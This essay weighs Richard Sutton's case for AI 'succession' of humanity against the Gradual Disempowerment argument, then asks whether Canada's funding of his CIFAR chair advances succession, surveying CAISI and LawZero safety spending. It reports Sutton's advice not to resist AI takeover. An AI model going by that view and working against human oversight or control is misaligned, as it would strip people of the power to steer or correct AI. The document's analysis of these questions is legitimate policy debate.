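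Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument with the economy. Labour receives about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of it. Companies serve people because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. States also depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence protects people at least as much as voting does, though people may not notice it because they have never lived without it.

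This also responds to Sutton's remark that most people have little influence anyway. An ordinary citizen cannot decide who controls the bombs, but even a dictator needs millions of citizens to keep working. If AI could do their jobs better and more cheaply, they would lose that influence over the state, and far more people would be as powerless as Sutton says they already are.

Attempts to fix one part of the problem may make another part worse. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that rely on oil revenue, whose governments can often ignore their citizens. The comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions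 may therefore survive when a state stops depending on its citizens for taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are today but have little say in what happens. Under absolute disempowerment, they might be unable to afford land, energy or food, because AI-run businesses could use the same resources more profitably. Early prosperity would not rule this out. In one simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

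The comfortable retirement Sutton imagines for humanity resembles the first outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues still count as an enormous loss because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its own ends. Sutton would probably call that entitlement. Better forecasts would not settle this part of the dispute, because it is about values. In the second outcome, people can't afford food, and they can object to that without claiming any right to rule the universe. Sutton has given no good reason to think that a retired humanity would continue to be supported.

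Both forecasts assume that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for taking uninterrupted progress for granted. Sutton claims only that succession will come eventually, so an interruption would matter less to his argument than to a forecast for the next few decades, though it could still give people time to prepare.

Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, though they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They suggest measuring how much economic activity AI controls, taxing its revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI ownership of assets. They expect these limits to be stopgaps and to work only with international coordination, which Sutton's first premise gives some reason to doubt. Duvenaud has since made the case in The Guardian. According to the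 Schwartz Reisman Institute's summary, *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, he asks people to track AI's influence, regulate it, strengthen their ability to organise and learn how to steer civilisation.

These proposals are the general kind of mechanism Sutton called for in 2015. But several would require governments to protect humans by limiting what AIs may own or decide, and he now opposes centralized control for that purpose.

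## What public funding of Sutton's work implies

Someone alarmed by Sutton's case for succession might also object to his chair, on the grounds that public money supports Sutton, Sutton favours succession, and so public money advances succession. Many taxpayers might sympathise, since half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, according to the federal government's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026).

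As it stands, the argument is invalid because its premises are about a person and its conclusion is about what the money does. If a chairholder in medical imaging campaigned for lower taxes, that would not make her grant a grant for lower taxes. The same reasoning would also prove that Canada works against succession, because some of its other chairholders want to prevent it.

The objector could repair the argument by adding the premise that paying Sutton amounts to endorsing his opinion, or that his research makes succession more likely whatever the government thinks of it. The claim about endorsement is weak, and the much stronger claim about his research has surprisingly little to do with his opinions.

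### Does the chair endorse his views?

A government can fund a researcher for their record, or a line of research for its results, without endorsing the researcher's other opinions. The chairs are mostly awarded for the first reason. CIFAR says the programme aims to recruit the world's leading AI researchers and keep those already in Canada. Outside scientists review the nominees, and none of the conditions CIFAR published in 2018 concerns safety or a nominee's views on the future of AI. Sutton's renewal is therefore evidence that reviewers thought well of his research, but hardly any evidence that they agree with him about succession.

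CIFAR's statement on institutional neutrality (CIFAR, 2024) also covers what its researchers say in public. It commits CIFAR to academic freedom, defined as freedom "to spread knowledge, collaborate, teach, learn and discover without interference". CIFAR promises to stay neutral on "specific world events, political or social action", and might take a stance only when funders' policies inhibit its mission. Members of the CIFAR community may express their own views on these matters, but what they say "will never represent the position of CIFAR as a charitable organization".

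CIFAR probably had wars and protests in mind rather than forecasts about superintelligence, and it doesn't define who belongs to its community. But it lists the chairholders in its directory of people, and Sutton's call to avoid centralized control of AI is clearly political. The commitment to academic freedom would cover the rest of what he says.

The statement makes clear that Sutton doesn't speak for CIFAR, but his title may still lead audiences to take him more seriously. In its *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026), CIFAR calls the chairholders an "elite cohort". The Government of Canada goes further and names Sutton, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as one of the "three so-called godfathers of AI". Journalists usually give that label to Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, so the government gives Sutton a higher status than they usually do.

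The chair probably adds little to Sutton's authority, because the Turing Award is far better known. The objector has a stronger case against the government's praise of Sutton, but that praise is for his science. In the same document, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, promises that AI will serve Canadians, "not the other way around", which is hard to reconcile with welcoming AI as humanity's successor.

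The Canada CIFAR AI Chair title also helps people who disagree with Sutton. When the federal government launched its AI safety institute in 2024, it published a statement by Bengio that fast progress in AI made substantial investment in safety research "essential". The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) lists "Canada CIFAR AI Chair" among Bengio's credentials.

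If reviewers could turn Sutton down for his views on succession, they would have to decide which forecasts about AI are acceptable, and researchers who predict catastrophe could fail that test as easily as he could. The 2018 advisory committee included both LeCun, who dismisses fears of an AI takeover, and Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and those two would probably not have agreed on a test. The problem remains even if, as an objector could argue, CIFAR knew Sutton's views when it renewed his chair. By May 2026, nearly three years had passed since he told an audience in Shanghai not to resist succession.

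### Does the research make succession more likely?

Sutton's research aims at agents that keep learning, set their own subgoals and plan over long periods. Succession in his sense would probably require machines with abilities like these, at least if the successors are AIs rather than augmented humans. The chair helped pay for the plasticity experiments, which address one of the obstacles to building such agents. The causal complaint therefore has some merit, because public money is helping to make possible the kind of agent that could take over from people.

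But a chairholder who did the same work and dreaded AI succession would contribute just as much to it. Anyone who objects to Sutton's chair because his work contributes to succession should also object to funding others who try to make learning agents more capable, including some of his colleagues in Edmonton. That position is coherent, but it is an objection to a good part of the programme. Singling Sutton out for saying openly where he thinks the work leads would mainly teach other researchers to keep quiet.

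His opinions do matter in one respect, because the chair lets him choose what he researches. A researcher in his field who feared succession might spend the same money on keeping reinforcement-learning agents under human control, or on the reward-design problem that Byrnes raised. Sutton thinks AIs don't need to share people's goals, so he has less reason to prioritize that work.

Without the chair, Sutton would very likely have carried on with a student or two fewer. It brings in perhaps $114,000 a year, he worked on the same questions for decades before he had it, and he now has a company devoted to them. Students can matter more than their cost suggests, though. Khurram Javed was Sutton's doctoral student before they founded Oak Lab together, but whether the chair paid for any of his training is not public.

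The answer also depends on whether Sutton is right about how to build AI. His research may contribute almost nothing to succession if language models lead to superintelligence first, but it could contribute a great deal if they stall, as he expects. People who share his technical views but not his hopes for succession, as Byrnes roughly does, therefore have the most reason to worry about the chair.

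A funder could respond to this worry without judging anyone's opinions. It could ask all nominees how their research might cause serious harm and what they would do about it, much as funders already do for work on dangerous pathogens. Sutton's answer might be unusual, but reviewers could judge it as part of a research plan.

### Chairholders who want to prevent it

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, had his chair renewed on the same day as Sutton. Hemmadi describes him as working on AI safety at the University of Toronto. Duvenaud wants people to track and regulate AI's growing influence, while Sutton advises them not to resist succession.

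David Krueger of the Université de Montréal also holds a chair, through Mila, and is another author of *Gradual Disempowerment*. Two of the six people who wrote the most direct reply to Sutton's optimism are therefore on the same federal programme as him.

Bengio, who founded Mila, is the best-known chairholder on that side. He warns that AI could cause catastrophes, and CIFAR's page about the chairs links to his TED talk on the subject. He wants dependable checks on what AIs do, while Sutton hopes for cooperation with them. In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that is developing AI to oversee the agents that leading companies deploy.

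Other chairholders work on more immediate problems. *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* (Brooks, 2025) reported the renewal of Golnoosh Farnadi's chair at McGill University. Farnadi studies fairness and how to make models behave consistently with human values.

This mixture is good evidence against the charge of endorsement, because CIFAR can't agree with both Sutton and Duvenaud. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about the research, because a paper on the dangers of advanced agents doesn't undo a paper that makes them easier to build.

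### The Canadian AI Safety Institute

The federal department that pays for the chairs also houses the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI), which the government launched on 12 November 2024 with an initial budget of $50 million over five years. The institute's research has two streams. CIFAR funds projects that researchers propose, and the National Research Council carries out projects that the government chooses, on subjects such as cybersecurity.

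CIFAR received $27 million for its stream. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR spent $2.4 million of this on 12 projects in 2025, an average of $200,000 each. At that rate the money would last about eleven years, but first years are often slow, and in early 2026 CIFAR announced two more commitments of about $1 million each.

The programme's remit includes the loss of human control over increasingly autonomous systems, which is close to what Sutton's critics fear. But the projects Davidson highlights are a tool for detecting disinformation campaigns, work on the risks of companion chatbots, and a study of how reliable 11 leading models are. This matches the directors' plan. Lowey (2025) reported in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* that they would begin with current and emerging risks rather than the possibility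 that superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. So not all funding labelled "AI safety" goes towards preventing succession.

In July 2025 CAISI and CIFAR joined the UK's AI Security Institute in funding alignment research. CIFAR said it was proud to help "ensure advanced AI systems remain aligned with human values" (Government of Canada, 2025). CIFAR evidently doesn't think its neutrality prevents it from taking a position on this, and its position differs from Sutton's. Canada and the UK renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026, during Solomon's visit to London (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026).

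### The June 2026 strategy and LawZero

On 4 June 2026, two weeks after CIFAR renewed Sutton's chair, Prime Minister Mark Carney launched a national strategy, AI for All. *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026) gives the total in its title. The strategy includes $50 million to expand CAISI, which will track emerging risks, do technical research and evaluate AI models. The government did not explain how this relates to the $50 million it announced in 2024, though the word "expand" suggests that the 2026 money is new.

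That is about 2% of the total. CAISI's original budget was also about 2% of the $2.4 billion package it belonged to. By comparison, the three national institutes will get $130 million for turning research into businesses (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). Most of the other measures that the strategy lists under safety deal with privacy, deepfakes, elections and cyber threats. David Hornsby, a vice-provost at Carleton University, told University Affairs that he would have liked more recognition of the need for human decision-making.

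The strategy includes a promise to increase the number of chairs to nearly 200 but no budget for them. Its figure of 130 existing chairs seems to be out of date, since CIFAR counted 143 in May. The increase would therefore be roughly 57 to 70 chairs. At the May round's average of $571,000 each, they would cost $33 million to $40 million, somewhat less than the new money for CAISI. Keeping the existing chairs going would cost much more. According to Hemmadi, CIFAR and the institutes asked in July 2025 for $186 million to extend the programme to 2036.

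None of this chair money is designated for safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's (2026) announcement placed the chairs under sovereignty and CAISI under building trust. The federal government is giving CIFAR $208 million over the ten years to 2031 for academic talent, training and research, including the chairs. Some of that money goes to safety researchers such as Duvenaud and Krueger, but it also pays for work on drug discovery, self-driving cars and insect identification. CIFAR does not publish the share that goes to safety.

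The largest federal commitment to safety came three months after the strategy. On 16 September 2026, Canada and Germany promised up to $300 million to Bengio's organisation, LawZero (LawZero, 2026). Canada is contributing $150 million and Germany 100 million euros, according to *Canada is investing $150M to make AI safer. Will it work?* (Yoon, 2026). LawZero will use the money to open an office in Berlin and set up a computing partnership in Canada, according to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026).

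The federal government is backing LawZero's research because of its aim. In the June strategy, it had already praised LawZero, saying its mission puts Canada "at the centre of the global effort" to keep AI aligned with human interests. It has made no comparable statement in favour of succession. Since November 2024, the government has promised between $200 million and $250 million for AI safety, including LawZero, depending on whether June's $50 million is new. The rough estimate of $1.4 million for Sutton's two terms is less than 1% of Canada's commitment to LawZero alone.
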